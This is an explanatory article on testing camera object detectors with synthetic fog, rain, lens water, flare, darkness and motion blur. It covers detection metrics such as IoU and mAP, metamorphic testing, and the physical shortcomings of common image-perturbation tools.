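# Testing camera-based object detectors with synthetic weather, lighting and motion blur

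## What an object detector outputs, how it is scored and what metamorphic testing is

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it, with a rectangle around each. Cars use detectors to find pedestrians and other vehicles, search-and-rescue teams run them on drone footage, and refurbishing robots use them to identify objects on laptops. Almost all detectors today are neural networks, which learn the task from photographs on which people have drawn the rectangles. A network that does well on clear daylight photographs can still fail in fog or at night, and its developers want to discover such failures before anyone depends on it.

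Testing a detector on real photographs of bad weather is difficult because such photographs are scarce. Dense fog is rare in most places, and driving in it is dangerous. Testers cannot choose the fog's density or photograph the same street with the same traffic both with and without fog, so when accuracy drops between two sets of photographs, part of the drop may come from other differences between the scenes. Drawing boxes by hand is slow even on a clear image, and on a foggy one the annotator must also decide whether a grey patch is a pedestrian. An adequate test also has to cover combinations of conditions, and it is hard to collect images of them all. Five kinds of weather, four levels of light and three speeds already make sixty combinations. *Datamorphic Testing* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about automatic passport gates, where the traveller may wear glasses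 or makeup, the passport photo may be years old and the camera may have dust on its lens.

So testers add computer-generated fog to clear photographs that already have labels. The labels remain usable as long as the objects remain visible, and testers can set the fog's density and compare each foggy image with the clear original. They need separate evidence to determine how far results on synthetic fog carry over to real fog.

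### Boxes, classes and confidences

An object detector outputs a list of detections, each with a box, a class and a confidence. The box is four numbers, the pixel coordinates of its edges. The class is a word from a fixed list, such as "car". The confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that the detector uses to rank its detections. *Demonstrating Fog/Haze Perturbations*, a tutorial for NRTK, a software library that alters test images, gives a typical example. It runs a small model from YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, on one drone photograph and gets 23 detections (5 persons, 15 cars, 1 motorcycle and 2 trucks). A car that the detector missed would not be in this list, so missed objects cannot be identified from the output alone.

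Most applications discard detections below some confidence threshold. *AegisBench*, a 2026 audit of aerial person detection for search and rescue, sets this threshold at 0.30 for its YOLOv11 model. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but also correct detections.

An evaluation program scores the output by comparing the detector's boxes with the labels, which are boxes that people drew. A detector's box almost never matches the label exactly, so the program measures how much they overlap, usually with intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

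If a label is 100 by 100 pixels and a detection of the same size is 20 pixels too far to the right, the two share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000. The IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or 0.67, which passes the common threshold of 0.5. At a shift of 40 pixels, they share 6,000 and cover 14,000, so the IoU is 0.43 and the detection fails. A detection shifted only sideways fails once the shift exceeds a third of the box's width. A shift of 20 pixels both sideways and down also fails, with an IoU of 0.47. Because the limit is proportional to the box's size, a detection of a distant pedestrian 15 pixels wide can be off by only 5 pixels sideways, and small objects fail this check more easily than large ones.

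A detection counts as correct if it has the same class as a label and enough overlap with it. Each label can serve only once. When two detections compete for one car, the more confident one gets it and the other counts as a false alarm. Three tallies come out of this:

- true positives, the detections with a matching label;
- false positives, the detections without one;
- false negatives, the labels that no detection matched.

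A box in the wrong place counts as a false positive, and the object it was meant for counts as a false negative. A truck detected as a car also produces both errors. These counts therefore don't separate faults that an engineer might want to keep apart. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) sorts failures into wrong class, wrong place, missed object and ambiguous prediction. It takes experiments to find out which of these a given kind of weather causes. In *AegisBench*, YOLOv11 mostly failed under image corruption by missing persons. The share of persons it found ranged from almost none to almost all, while the boxes of those it still found stayed nearly the same.

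### From matches to a single score

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found, TP / (TP + FN). It is easy to raise either one at the expense of the other. A detector that returns only its highest-confidence box will have high precision but low recall, and one that covers the image in boxes will have high recall but low precision.

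Average precision (AP) combines the two without committing to any one confidence threshold. The evaluation program sorts all detections of a class by confidence, goes down the list, and works out precision and recall anew at each step. AP is the area under the resulting curve of precision against recall. Suppose there are three labelled cars, and the detector returns four boxes, which turn out in order of confidence to be correct, wrong, correct and wrong:

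| Rank | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| 2 | wrong | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| 3 | correct | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 4 | wrong | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

Each of the three labelled cars accounts for a third of the recall. The detector finds the first at a precision of 1.00 and the second at 0.67, and it misses the third, so AP is (1.00 + 0.67 + 0) / 3 = 0.56. If fog then makes the detector lose its second correct box, the remaining boxes are, in order, correct, wrong and wrong, and AP falls to 0.33.

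If the fog in this example only lowers the detector's confidence in the second car, moving its box to the bottom of the list, AP falls to 0.50 even though the detector still finds the same objects. If the fog instead removes the false alarm at rank 2, AP rises to 0.67. The false alarm at rank 4 in the original list does not affect AP because no correct detection comes after it. A change in AP between clear and foggy images can therefore have several causes, and identifying them requires examining the boxes.

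The score also depends a little on the software, so only scores from the same software are safe to compare. Some programs measure the full area under the curve, and others sample the curve at fixed points. NRTK configures its metric to sample eleven recall values, which would change the two scores above to 0.55 and 0.36.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over the object classes. Every class has equal weight, however many objects it has, so a rare class can change the score considerably on a small test set. Suppose that the labels for the drone photograph with 15 cars and 1 motorcycle agree with the detector's 23 boxes. If the detector then misses the motorcycle, the AP for that class falls from 1 to 0 and the mAP over four classes falls by 0.25, whereas missing one car lowers the mAP by about 0.02.

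The suffix gives the IoU threshold, so under mAP@50 a detection needs an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as correct. *Cognitive-YOLO* (2025) describes a stricter version, mAP@50:95, which averages the results at ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The box with the 20-pixel error would count as correct at only four of these thresholds, and at 0.95 a 100-pixel box can be off by at most about two and a half pixels. For weather tests, mAP@50 is usually more useful if the main concern is whether the detector finds the pedestrian at all.

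*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) cautions that average precision (AP) is meant for comparing algorithms and gives rather little information about how well a particular configuration performs in absolute terms. An mAP of 0.56 does not translate into a number of pedestrians missed per hour, because the vehicle runs at one confidence threshold and AP sums over all of them. Comparing a detector's AP on clear images with its AP on foggy versions of them is much closer to the measure's intended use.

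### Testing when nobody knows the right answer

Everything described so far requires labels. Software engineers call whatever supplies the right answer for a test an oracle, and they call the lack of a practical one the oracle problem. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, take the problem from a 1982 article by Elaine Weyuker and illustrate it with a program that looks for the shortest route between two points in a network. If the network is large, it is hard to confirm that the program's answer is the shortest route. But if every road can carry traffic both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so a tester can run the program in both directions and compare the results. In their example, a program with a deliberate mistake returns a route of length 34, which looks plausible. The reversed query, together with queries for two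 parts of the route, exposes the mistake. They named the technique metamorphic testing because new test cases evolve out of old ones, particularly those the program had apparently passed.

*Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, Poon and colleagues, 2021) illustrates metamorphic testing with the sine function. Suppose a program returns 0.4695 for the sine of 28°. Few people could say whether that is right, but the sine function repeats every 360°, so the program must return the same value for 388°. If it does not, it has a fault, and the tester can detect this without knowing the true sine of 28°. The paper then applies the same idea to images. A network that names the animal in a photograph should give the same name for the photograph's mirror image. If the two names differ, at least one is wrong.

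A rule of this kind is called a metamorphic relation. It states how a program's outputs on two or more related inputs must fit together. Under Zhu and colleagues' definition, the relation must hold if the program is correct on all of those inputs. If it fails, at least one output is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which. The relation can also hold when the program is wrong. For example, a sine program that returned 0 for every angle would always pass the 360° test.

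Fog doesn't create, remove or move a car, so the metamorphic relation is that a detector should return the same detections on the foggy image as on the clear one, within some tolerance because boxes and confidences always shift slightly. If a box disappears in the fog, either the detector has missed a car or the box on the clear image was a mistake. A detector that misses the same cyclist in both images still passes the test.

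Testers often have an oracle for photographs, because somebody has already labelled the originals. *Object-based Metamorphic Testing through Image Structuring* (2020) describes the common practice of giving a new image the same expected result as the image it came from. The boxes must be mirrored if the image is, but a foggy image can keep the original boxes unless the fog is too thick for anyone to see the object. Metamorphic testing is still useful when labels exist, and *PSALM* (2025) notes that it applies whether or not the oracle problem arises.

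A foggy image can then be scored by comparing the detections with the inherited human labels, or with the detector's own output on the clear image, which needs no labels. NRTK uses the second method. It treats the 23 boxes from the clear drone photograph as the truth and computes mAP@50 against them as the haze thickens. With no haze the score should be 1.0, however poor the detector is. This relative mAP measures how little the detections change, so a poor detector can still score well. If a photograph contains ten cars and the detector finds the same six in clear air and in fog, its recall against human labels is 0.6 both times, while its relative score stays at 1.0.

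### Seeds, mutants and scenarios

Much of the vocabulary for these tests comes from Zhu and colleagues at Oxford Brookes University. The original photograph is the *seed image*, the program that alters it is a *mutation operator* (the Oxford Brookes group calls it a datamorphism), and the altered photograph is a *mutant*. An operator takes the seed image and one or more parameters. The most important parameter in weather tests is *severity*, which is how strongly the operator acts. Severity scales differ between tools, so a severity of 2 in one has no fixed relation to a severity of 2 in another. For example, the haze setting in NRTK starts at 0, which leaves the image unchanged, and has no upper limit, while *AegisBench* uses three numbered levels.

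The method can produce many test cases from a few seeds. To test four commercial and open-source face-recognition systems, Zhu and colleagues took 200 portraits as seeds and applied 13 operators that make changes such as adding glasses or changing hair colour, which produced 2,600 mutants. Their metamorphic relation was that each system should rate a seed and its mutant at least 80 per cent similar. Testers can also apply operators in sequence, for example to add darkness and then rain. Where no one can write a convincing operator for a condition, they advise treating it as a normal condition and collecting real images. Their approach does not strictly need a metamorphic relation, because a tester can also use mutants just to explore where a program's answer changes. *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (2021)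 describes the lack of this requirement as the main difference from metamorphic testing.

A *scenario* is one operating condition together with the test images that represent it. *ScenEval* (2024) defines the term as an operational situation in a given use of a system. It describes how transformation operators turn the data of a seed scenario, such as a dry road at noon, into the data of a mutant scenario, such as the same road in fog. The tester then computes a separate mAP for each scenario. A *weak scenario* is one on which the detector scores clearly worse than on the seed scenarios.

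Keeping the scores for each condition separate matters because an average can hide a collapse in one condition, or gains in some and losses in others. In *AegisBench*, three ordinary detectors fell to an mAP@50 of 0.001 or less at the highest low-light severity. Retraining with augmented images raised one of them, RT-DETR, to 0.134 there, but its score dropped by more than 0.03 on 17 of the 24 other conditions.

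The word "mutant" has an older meaning in software engineering, which still causes confusion. In classical mutation testing, the tester makes small changes to the *program*, such as replacing an "and" with an "or", and checks whether the existing tests detect them. Each altered program is a mutant, and a test "kills" it by giving a different result than on the original program. This measures how good the tests are, because a test suite that kills few mutants would probably miss real bugs too.

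Researchers also apply this older method to object detectors. *UAMTERS* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes mutants of a detector by switching off randomly chosen parts of its neural network while it runs. It feeds the same images to the original and the mutant, then matches their boxes by class and an IoU above 0.5. A box that only the original returns is a "miss", and one that only the mutant returns is a "ghost". *UAMTERS* uses these differences to grade the images as a test suite. A synthetic weather test compares detections before and after adding fog in almost the same way, but its mutants are the altered images, and it grades the unchanged detector.

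## How fog, rain, flare, darkness, lens water and motion blur are computed

A weather operator calculates new pixel values from those of the seed image. Some operators also use a *depth map*, which gives the distance from the camera to whatever each pixel shows. Some calculations follow the physics of light in fog or water, while others produce something that looks about right.

Automold, a small open-source Python library for road images, mostly paints its effects onto the photograph. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, used it for fog, rain, snow, shadow, flare, brightness and darkness. *weather aug utils*, a file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains the full code for its short functions, and an introduction to Automold on Tencent Cloud includes the same code for rain and brightness. Other tools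 have copied its methods. Abdullayev, in *icevision_RandomFog*, names Automold as the source of that fog function, and the rain function in Albumentations, a popular library for altering training images, has the same default streak colour, blur and dimming. The Automold figures below are derived from the code for a 1,280 by 720 pixel photograph.

### Fog

Fog droplets scatter light. On the way from a car to the camera, they scatter some of the car's light out of the line of sight and some daylight into it. If they remove a fraction β of the light per metre, then over a short distance dx the light I changes by β(A − I)dx, where A is the brightness of the fog itself. Adding up these changes over the whole distance d gives the standard fog equation, Koschmieder's law:

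I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is the pixel's value in the clear photograph, and t, the transmission, is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. Two neighbouring points at the same distance receive the same added term A(1 − t), where A is the fog's pixel value, so the difference between them is multiplied by t. If a dark car has a pixel value of 40 and the road beside it 120, the difference of 80 falls to 59 at t = 0.74 and to 18 at t = 0.22.

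Meteorologists describe fog by its visibility, the distance at which the contrast of a dark object against the sky falls to 5%. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, visibility is about 3/β. (An older convention with a 2% limit gives 3.9/β.) A visibility of 100 m therefore means a β of 0.03 per metre. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) sets its fog in this way, at visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 m, on photographs from the KITTI driving dataset. It uses Mie theory, which gives the scattering and absorption of a spherical droplet from its radius and the wavelength of the light. One reason it gives for using synthetic fog is that real fog datasets usually lack a visibility figure. The equation gives the following remaining contrast:

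| Distance to object | Visibility 30 m | Visibility 50 m | Visibility 75 m | Visibility 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 37% | 55% | 67% | 74% |
| 25 m | 8% | 22% | 37% | 47% |
| 50 m | 1% | 5% | 14% | 22% |

An operator without depth data has to use the same value of t for every object. At 100 m visibility, a value of 50% is right only for objects about 23 m away. A car at 10 m looks too foggy, and a car at 50 m keeps more than twice the contrast it should. A detector's score could therefore be too low for near objects and too high for distant ones, and neither error would be visible in the average score.

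Depth is therefore the difficult input to obtain. The Waymo driving dataset has no depth images, so *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) estimates depth from the photographs. Errors in depth make the simulated fog too thin or too thick. If the estimate puts a car at 40 m when it is at 50 m, the car keeps 30% of its contrast instead of 22%. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), which presents a fog generator called Clear2Fog, reports structural failures when a depth map is filled in from sparse laser measurements, and adds a model that estimates distances in metres from the image.

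Many depth models estimate only relative depth, not distance in metres. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) uses one such model, MiDaS, on images of drones and rescales the depths to make images comparable, so β becomes a severity setting that doesn't correspond to a fixed visibility. The paper points out that β can differ between studies because of depth scaling, even if the fog is not physically denser. A value such as β = 2 is therefore hard to interpret without the units of d.

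The fog's brightness A also needs a value. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* describes earlier work that chose A at random from sky colours in 500 real foggy images. Clear2Fog instead calculates A from the photograph being altered and keeps the fog a neutral grey.

Automold's fog function uses no depth map. It scatters filled white circles over the photograph, each with an opacity of 0.08 times the severity, and then blurs the whole image. At full severity, painting one circle is equivalent to applying the fog equation with A = 255 and t = 0.92. Under n circles t is 0.92 to the power n, so the number of circles takes the place of distance. The function paints 42 circles at this severity, each 426 pixels across. A pixel in the middle of the frame lies under about eleven of them on average and keeps about 40% of its contrast, while a pixel in the corner lies under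 an average of 0.5 circles and hardly changes. The fog in Albumentations' own version is also usually stronger toward the centre, according to its documentation. This is slightly realistic for driving photographs, where the distant road is often near the centre, but a lorry just ahead would also be there and would get the same heavy fog.

The severity setting changes the opacity, size and number of the circles and the width of the blur. The number of circles can fall as severity rises. For example, Automold paints 63 circles at severity 0.5 and 42 at full severity, though the 63 are smaller and fainter. At full severity the blur averages over squares of 42 by 42 pixels, which is enough to erase a distant pedestrian even without any white. The fog equation contains no blur, so a detector that fails on Automold's fog may have failed because of the blur, and improving its handling of low contrast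 might not help.

Some operators fall between the two approaches and apply the fog equation with an invented depth. The newer fog function in Albumentations bases depth on each pixel's position, for example by treating the top of the frame as far and the bottom as near. NRTK accepts a real depth map, but its tutorial uses a gradient that runs from 1.0 at the top to 0.2 at the bottom. This is reasonable for flat ground but wrong for anything tall, since the roof of a nearby bus gets more fog than its wheels. If the user supplies neither depth nor sky colour, NRTK's operator only lowers the photograph's contrast. NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module* recommends the operator for early screening and says that it does not attempt full atmospheric physics.

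Even with perfect depth, the equation is only approximate because it assumes uniform fog and equal daylight from all sides. Real fog is patchy, forms halos around lamps and scatters a car's headlight beams back at the camera. Some methods surveyed in the Clear2Fog paper solve fuller light-transport equations to model scattering that is stronger in some directions. A sunny seed image also keeps its sharp shadows, which real fog would have removed.

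Noise is a less visible difference between synthetic and real fog. The equation multiplies everything in J by t, including the photograph's noise, so an object and its noise fade together. A program that knew t and A could recover the clear image, apart from rounding errors. In real fog, the camera adds noise after the fog has reduced the contrast, so no processing can fully recover the object. In this respect, synthetic fog is probably easier for a detector than real fog of the same density.

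### Rain

Only raindrops close to the camera appear as streaks in a photograph. A streak's length in the image depends partly on the camera's focal length, which can be given in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object one metre wide covers 100 pixels at 10 m. A 2 mm raindrop falls at roughly 6.5 m/s, or 65 mm during a 10 millisecond exposure. At 2 m from the camera, it leaves a streak 32 pixels long and one pixel wide. At 20 m, the streak is 3 pixels long and a tenth of a pixel wide, too thin to see individually. Together, the many drops at that distance act much like fog, lowering contrast more for objects farther away.

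Rain makes the road shiny. A smooth film of water reflects more light at shallow angles, and for a camera 1.3 m above the road, it reflects more than half of the light at a point 15 m ahead. The image shows upside-down reflections of cars and long smears of brake light in place of asphalt. Tyres also throw up spray, which can hide the lower half of the vehicle in front.

Automold models only the streaks. It draws straight grey lines at random positions, blurs the whole image over squares of 7 by 7 pixels and multiplies its lightness by 0.7. There is no severity between 0 and 1, only a choice of rain type and settings for the lines:

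| Rain type | Streaks | Length in pixels | Share of pixels covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drizzle | 1,196 | 10 | 1.3% |
| Default | 1,536 | 20 | 3.3% |
| Heavy | 1,536 | 30 | 5.0% |
| Torrential | 1,843 | 60 | 12.0% |

Automold applies the same blur and dimming to all four rain types, and both weaken the streaks. On a road with a pixel value of 100, a one-pixel streak of value 200 is 100 brighter than the road when Automold draws it, 14 brighter after the blur and 10 brighter after the dimming. So if a detector loses objects in "drizzle", the blur probably caused most of the losses. A tester can check this by applying the blur and dimming without the streaks.

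The code also appears to contain a mistake. If the user sets no slant, Automold uses a random one to place the streaks but draws them with the default value of −1, so they are all almost vertical. In real rain, seen from a car moving at 20 m/s, drops approach the camera much faster than they fall, and their streaks spread outwards from the direction of travel.

The lack of a continuous scale is a problem in tests that increase a condition's strength gradually. Pettersen and Zhu raised the strength of each condition in steps of 2.5% and recorded the average confidence of four detectors. Confidence declined gradually in fog, but in rain it dropped suddenly at about 40% and 60% for all four detectors. Pettersen and Zhu attribute these drops to the operator. Two drops would be expected if the scale switches from one rain type to another at those points.

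For snow, they found a sharp drop between 0% and 2.5%, then a gradual recovery. This may be because Automold's snow code multiplies by 2.5 the lightness of every pixel below a threshold. That threshold starts at 85 out of 255 when the severity is 0, so the first step above the unaltered image already brightens all the dark parts of the photograph.

*Rain Rendering for Evaluating and Improving Robustness to Bad Weather* is a more physical rain generator, a library that combines a simulation of the falling particles with physically based rendering. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists it with papers by Halder and colleagues (2019) and Tremblay and colleagues (2020). Such a renderer can give every drop a position in space and calculate its streak from the drop's motion, the exposure time and the light behind it. *Rain Effect Generator*, a program on Hugging Face, is simpler. It takes a photograph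 and a depth map, and uses separate functions to generate streaks from random noise, add fog that depends on depth and reduce the light. The program reproduces the streaks and the veil but not the wet road, which would require knowing where the road is and what it reflects.

Automold's rain includes neither drops on the lens nor reflections from the road. This omission matters because rain affects detection through both, according to work by Uřičář and colleagues that Pettersen and Zhu cite.

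### Water on the lens

A raindrop on the lens or its protective glass covers a far larger part of the image than one in the air. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 4 mm drop 30 mm in front of the camera appears about 133 pixels wide, and it stays in the same place from frame to frame. Automold has no operator for drops on the lens or glass.

The simplest way to simulate water drops on a lens is to paste a partly transparent layer of photographed or drawn drops over the seed image. The layer hides or lightens the scene behind each drop but doesn't shift it. A real drop acts as a small lens and shows a distorted view of a different part of the scene.

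A refracting operator works backwards from the camera. For each pixel under a drop, it follows a ray through the glass and the water to the drop's curved surface, where Snell's law determines how far it bends:

n(water) × sin(angle in water) = n(air) × sin(angle in air)

The refractive index n is about 1.33 for water and 1.0 for air. A ray that meets the drop's surface from inside at 30° leaves at about 42°, a turn of 12°. The pixel on that ray takes its colour from a part of the scene about 200 pixels away. Because the surface curves the opposite way on the other side of the drop, the scene usually appears upside down in it.

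NRTK's *Demonstrating Rain/Water Droplet Perturbations* documents an operator with the inputs for such a calculation. The user can set the angle of the glass, the focal length, the number and size of the drops, and the strength of a blur. Two constants, 1.0 and 1.33, are labelled "density" but are the refractive indices of air and water. The tutorial varies the size of the drops, then their number from 0 to 150, then the blur. There is no single severity setting, so a tester who wants one scale has to decide how these change together. Fifty small drops and five large ones might cover the same area but affect a detector differently, because a large drop can hide a whole pedestrian.

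The blur represents defocus, because a camera focused on the road can't also focus on a drop 30 mm away. With a lens opening of 3 mm, the edge of that drop spreads over about 100 pixels, nearly the width of the drop itself. Pasting in drops with crisp edges is therefore unrealistic and could bias the result in either direction. A detector might mistake a sharp outline for an object, or it might detect objects through clear gaps where real drops would blur into each other. An operator that works on still images also leaves out how drops grow, merge, slide and get wiped away.

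### Flare

When the sun or a headlight shines into a lens, some of the light bounces between the glass surfaces before it reaches the sensor. NRTK's *Demonstrating Lens Flare Perturbations* distinguishes two results. One is a bright haze that lowers contrast and can occur even when the source is just outside the frame. The other is a series of circles or other shapes, which photographers call ghosts, usually along a line from the source.

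The haze from lens flare adds light to the image, so I = J + V, where J is the original brightness, V is the added light and I is the result. The added light lowers contrast. For example, two patches with brightness 100 and 50 have a ratio of 2, but adding 50 units to each makes them 150 and 100, a ratio of 1.5. V depends on the angle to the light source and the state of the lens, but not on the distance to the object, as the light added by fog does.

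To simulate lens flare, Automold places a light source at a random point in the upper half of the image and draws eight nearly transparent circles along a line through it. For the glow, it stacks 40 white discs that become larger and fainter, up to a radius of 400 pixels. The glow hides almost all of the photograph within 100 pixels of the source and leaves about half of the original contrast at 200 pixels.

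Automold's flare hides objects near the sun but barely changes those on the other side of the frame. Real scattered light can reduce contrast across the whole image, and a scratched or dirty lens makes this worse. The sun can also make the camera shorten its exposure, which darkens pedestrians in the shade. Painting discs on the image does not reproduce this darkening. The overlay therefore mainly tests whether the detector can cope with a bright obstruction and some circles.

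The radius of the glow is the natural severity setting, and NRTK's examples use radii from 100 to 800 pixels. Radius alone is a poor predictor of difficulty, because a small flare over the only pedestrian interferes more with detection than a large one in empty sky. Automold places the source at random, so tests at two radii are comparable only if the tester fixes the source's position or averages over many images.

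### Darkness

To darken a photograph, Automold converts it to hue, lightness and saturation, then multiplies the lightness by one minus the severity. A severity of 0.6 leaves 40% of the lightness, and a severity of 1 makes the image black.

The multiplication makes the objects fainter but reduces the noise by the same factor, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. When a camera captures a scene in dim light, the ratio falls. Light arrives in separate photons, and if a pixel collects N of them on average, the count varies randomly by about √N, which gives a ratio of N/√N = √N. Reducing the light to 40%, from 1,000 photons to 400, therefore lowers the ratio from about 32 to 20, or to √0.4 ≈ 63% of its former value, as long as photon noise dominates.

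In deep shadow the loss is greater because the sensor's electronics also add noise. If this read noise is equivalent to 5 photons, a drop from 100 photons to 40 lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from 8.9 to 5.0, about 55% of its original value.

Cameras store pixel values on a curve that gives more of the available numbers to dark tones, roughly the light raised to the power 1/2.2. Multiplying the stored values by 0.4 therefore corresponds to cutting the light to about 13%, not 40%. With photon noise, the signal-to-noise ratio should then fall to about 36% of its original value. A more realistic darkening operator converts the stored values back to amounts of light, reduces them, adds random noise and then converts them again.

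Darkening an image without adding noise only lowers its pixel values, which many detectors can tolerate. In Pettersen and Zhu's experiment, confidence was stable until the darkness setting reached 90 to 95%. At 90%, the image still has about 25 distinct levels of lightness, which is enough to outline a car. This result doesn't show that the detector would work in a tenth of the daylight.

Roads at night are also unevenly lit. Headlights illuminate what is near and ahead, and because their light spreads out, an object at 40 m receives about a sixteenth of the light it would receive at 10 m. Reflective signs shine, oncoming headlights saturate the sensor, and a pedestrian outside the beam may be almost invisible in an image of normal average brightness. The camera's automatic exposure responds to low light with a longer exposure and more amplification, so night images are often not dark, but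 noisy and blurred, with streetlights as white blotches. Multiplying a daylight photograph by 0.4 reproduces none of these effects. The resulting image resembles one from a camera with a faulty exposure setting, and the operator is a reasonable test for that fault. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) lists wrong brightness as a camera failure, caused for example by a broken shutter that lets in too little light.

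### Motion blur

While the shutter is open, anything that moves across the view smears over several pixels. For sideways motion, the length of the smear follows from the same geometry as the rain streak:

shift in pixels = focal length in pixels × speed × exposure time / distance

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car crossing at 20 m/s at a distance of 10 m moves 20 pixels during a 10-millisecond exposure. At 40 m it moves 5 pixels. A pedestrian 1 m from a passing car's side camera would blur ten times as much as one at 10 m. The same calculation applies whether the camera or the object is moving. If only the object moves, it blurs while the background stays sharp, an effect that an operator that blurs the whole frame does not reproduce.

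When a camera rotates, the image shift does not depend on how far away objects are. A camera that rotates at 10 degrees per second shifts every part of the image by about 1.7 pixels in 10 milliseconds. A single blur pattern, called a kernel, approximates blur from rotation or vibration well.

A single kernel cannot reproduce driving forwards. As a car advances, everything in the image moves outwards from the point it is heading for, and the smear grows with the distance from that point:

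shift = distance from that point in pixels × speed × exposure time / distance to the object

A car travelling at 20 m/s advances 0.2 m during a 10-millisecond exposure. An object 10 m ahead smears over 10 pixels if it appears 500 pixels from the image centre, over 2 pixels if it appears 100 pixels from the centre, and not at all if it is at the centre. Road markings directly below the centre smear vertically, and a sign at the upper right smears diagonally. Computing this blur correctly requires a depth map and a different blur kernel for each part of the image.

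Automold's speed function reproduces some of this. It repeatedly averages horizontally over 15 pixels, on strips that become narrower toward the left and right edges, so the edges blur more than the middle. The blur depends only on position in the frame, so a parked car near the left edge gets the same blur at 5 m as at 100 m, although Tencent Cloud describes the result as blurring what is near and leaving distant scenery clear. The smear is always horizontal, even above and below the centre.

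Severity controls how far the blur reaches inwards and how many times Automold applies it. Even at a severity of 0, Automold blurs the outer quarter of the image on each side and filters the outermost strip seven times, so a test should use the seed image as its baseline. At a severity of 1, it makes 17 passes and leaves a band 340 pixels wide in the middle sharp. Severity has no conversion into kilometres per hour, which would require the focal length, the exposure time and the distances in the scene.

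### Several effects at once

Bad conditions usually occur together. Rain at night, for example, brings darkness, streaks, a wet lens, a longer exposure and glare from oncoming headlights. When testers apply several operators, the order matters, and the path of light through the camera suggests which order to use. Ceccarelli and Secci divide a camera into the lens, the body, a colour filter, the image sensor and the image signal processor. The processor turns the sensor's raw measurements into a picture, filling in missing colours, reducing noise, sharpening edges and compressing the file. They include rain, condensation, ice, dirt, flare and blur among lens failures, and classify any remaining noise as a processor failure.

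Following the light gives this order:

1. the lighting of the scene, including headlights;
2. fog and falling rain;
3. water on the lens, then flare inside it;
4. motion blur, which builds up during the exposure;
5. photon and sensor noise, followed by clipping of anything too bright to record;
6. noise reduction, sharpening and compression.

The order of effects changes the image. If a program darkens a photograph to 40% to simulate night and then paints a white flare, the centre of the flare has the full value of 255. If it paints the flare first, darkening reduces the centre to 102, which is grey. Order also matters for noise and motion blur. Averaging over 20 pixels reduces independent noise by a factor of about 4.5, so noise added before the blur largely disappears, whereas a real sensor adds much of its noise after the blur.

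Applying the effects in the right order does not fix the error caused by clipping. A headlight may be ten times as bright as the sensor can record, but the seed image stores it as 255, the maximum value. If the headlight is one pixel wide and a motion-blur operator spreads it over 20 pixels, each pixel receives about 13. The true brightness would have given each pixel about 127 and produced a bright streak. The seed image has already been through the whole camera, so the true brightness cannot be recovered from it. Raw images, or photographs with a larger brightness range, would help, but most labelled datasets contain ordinary compressed pictures.

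Combining operators can also apply the same effect twice. Automold's rain already dims the image by 30% and blurs it, so adding darkness and motion blur makes the image darker and blurrier than their settings indicate. It therefore helps to keep the images with each single effect. If a detector fails in dark rain, its results on those images show whether darkness or rain alone was enough to cause the failure.

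### Weather from generative models

A generative model can change all these things together without separate formulas. It learns from large numbers of pictures that snowy roads usually come with white verges, flat light and dirty cars. It can therefore make a road look wet or remove sharp shadows, changes that are difficult to make with pixel formulas.

Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, use Stable Diffusion XL to make fog, rain, glare, darkness and snow from frames of a driving simulator. This is a diffusion model, a network that learned to remove noise from images. To alter a frame, the program adds some noise to it, and the network then removes the noise in steps while a text prompt such as "snow" influences what it fills in. Two settings matter most. *Strength* determines how much noise the program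 adds, from none at 0 to a complete replacement at 1. *Guidance* determines how strongly the prompt counts. At each step the network predicts the noise with and without the prompt, and the program uses

prediction without prompt + guidance × (prediction with prompt − prediction without)

Zhang and colleagues use a low strength of 0.2, which keeps most of the road layout, and a high guidance of 10, which pushes the limited changes toward the requested weather. Their procedure then checks whether the new image still fits the conditions the driving system was designed for, and generates another if it doesn't.

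The model can also change objects, which makes the old labels wrong. It can turn a distant cyclist into a bush, add headlights to an empty road or change a van into a car, and the result may still look natural. If the cyclist is gone and the detector reports no cyclist, the evaluation program counts this correct answer as a miss. Small objects are especially likely to change because Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, in which each cell represents 8 by 8 pixels. A pedestrian 15 pixels wide covers only about two cells across and may change even when little noise is added.

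Lower strength reduces this risk but also limits how severe the weather can look, since dense fog has to change nearly every pixel. There is no setting for visibility in metres, and a strength of 0.4 does not produce twice as much snow as 0.2. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* lists controllability, less computation and easier use on new data as reasons for choosing a physics-based method.

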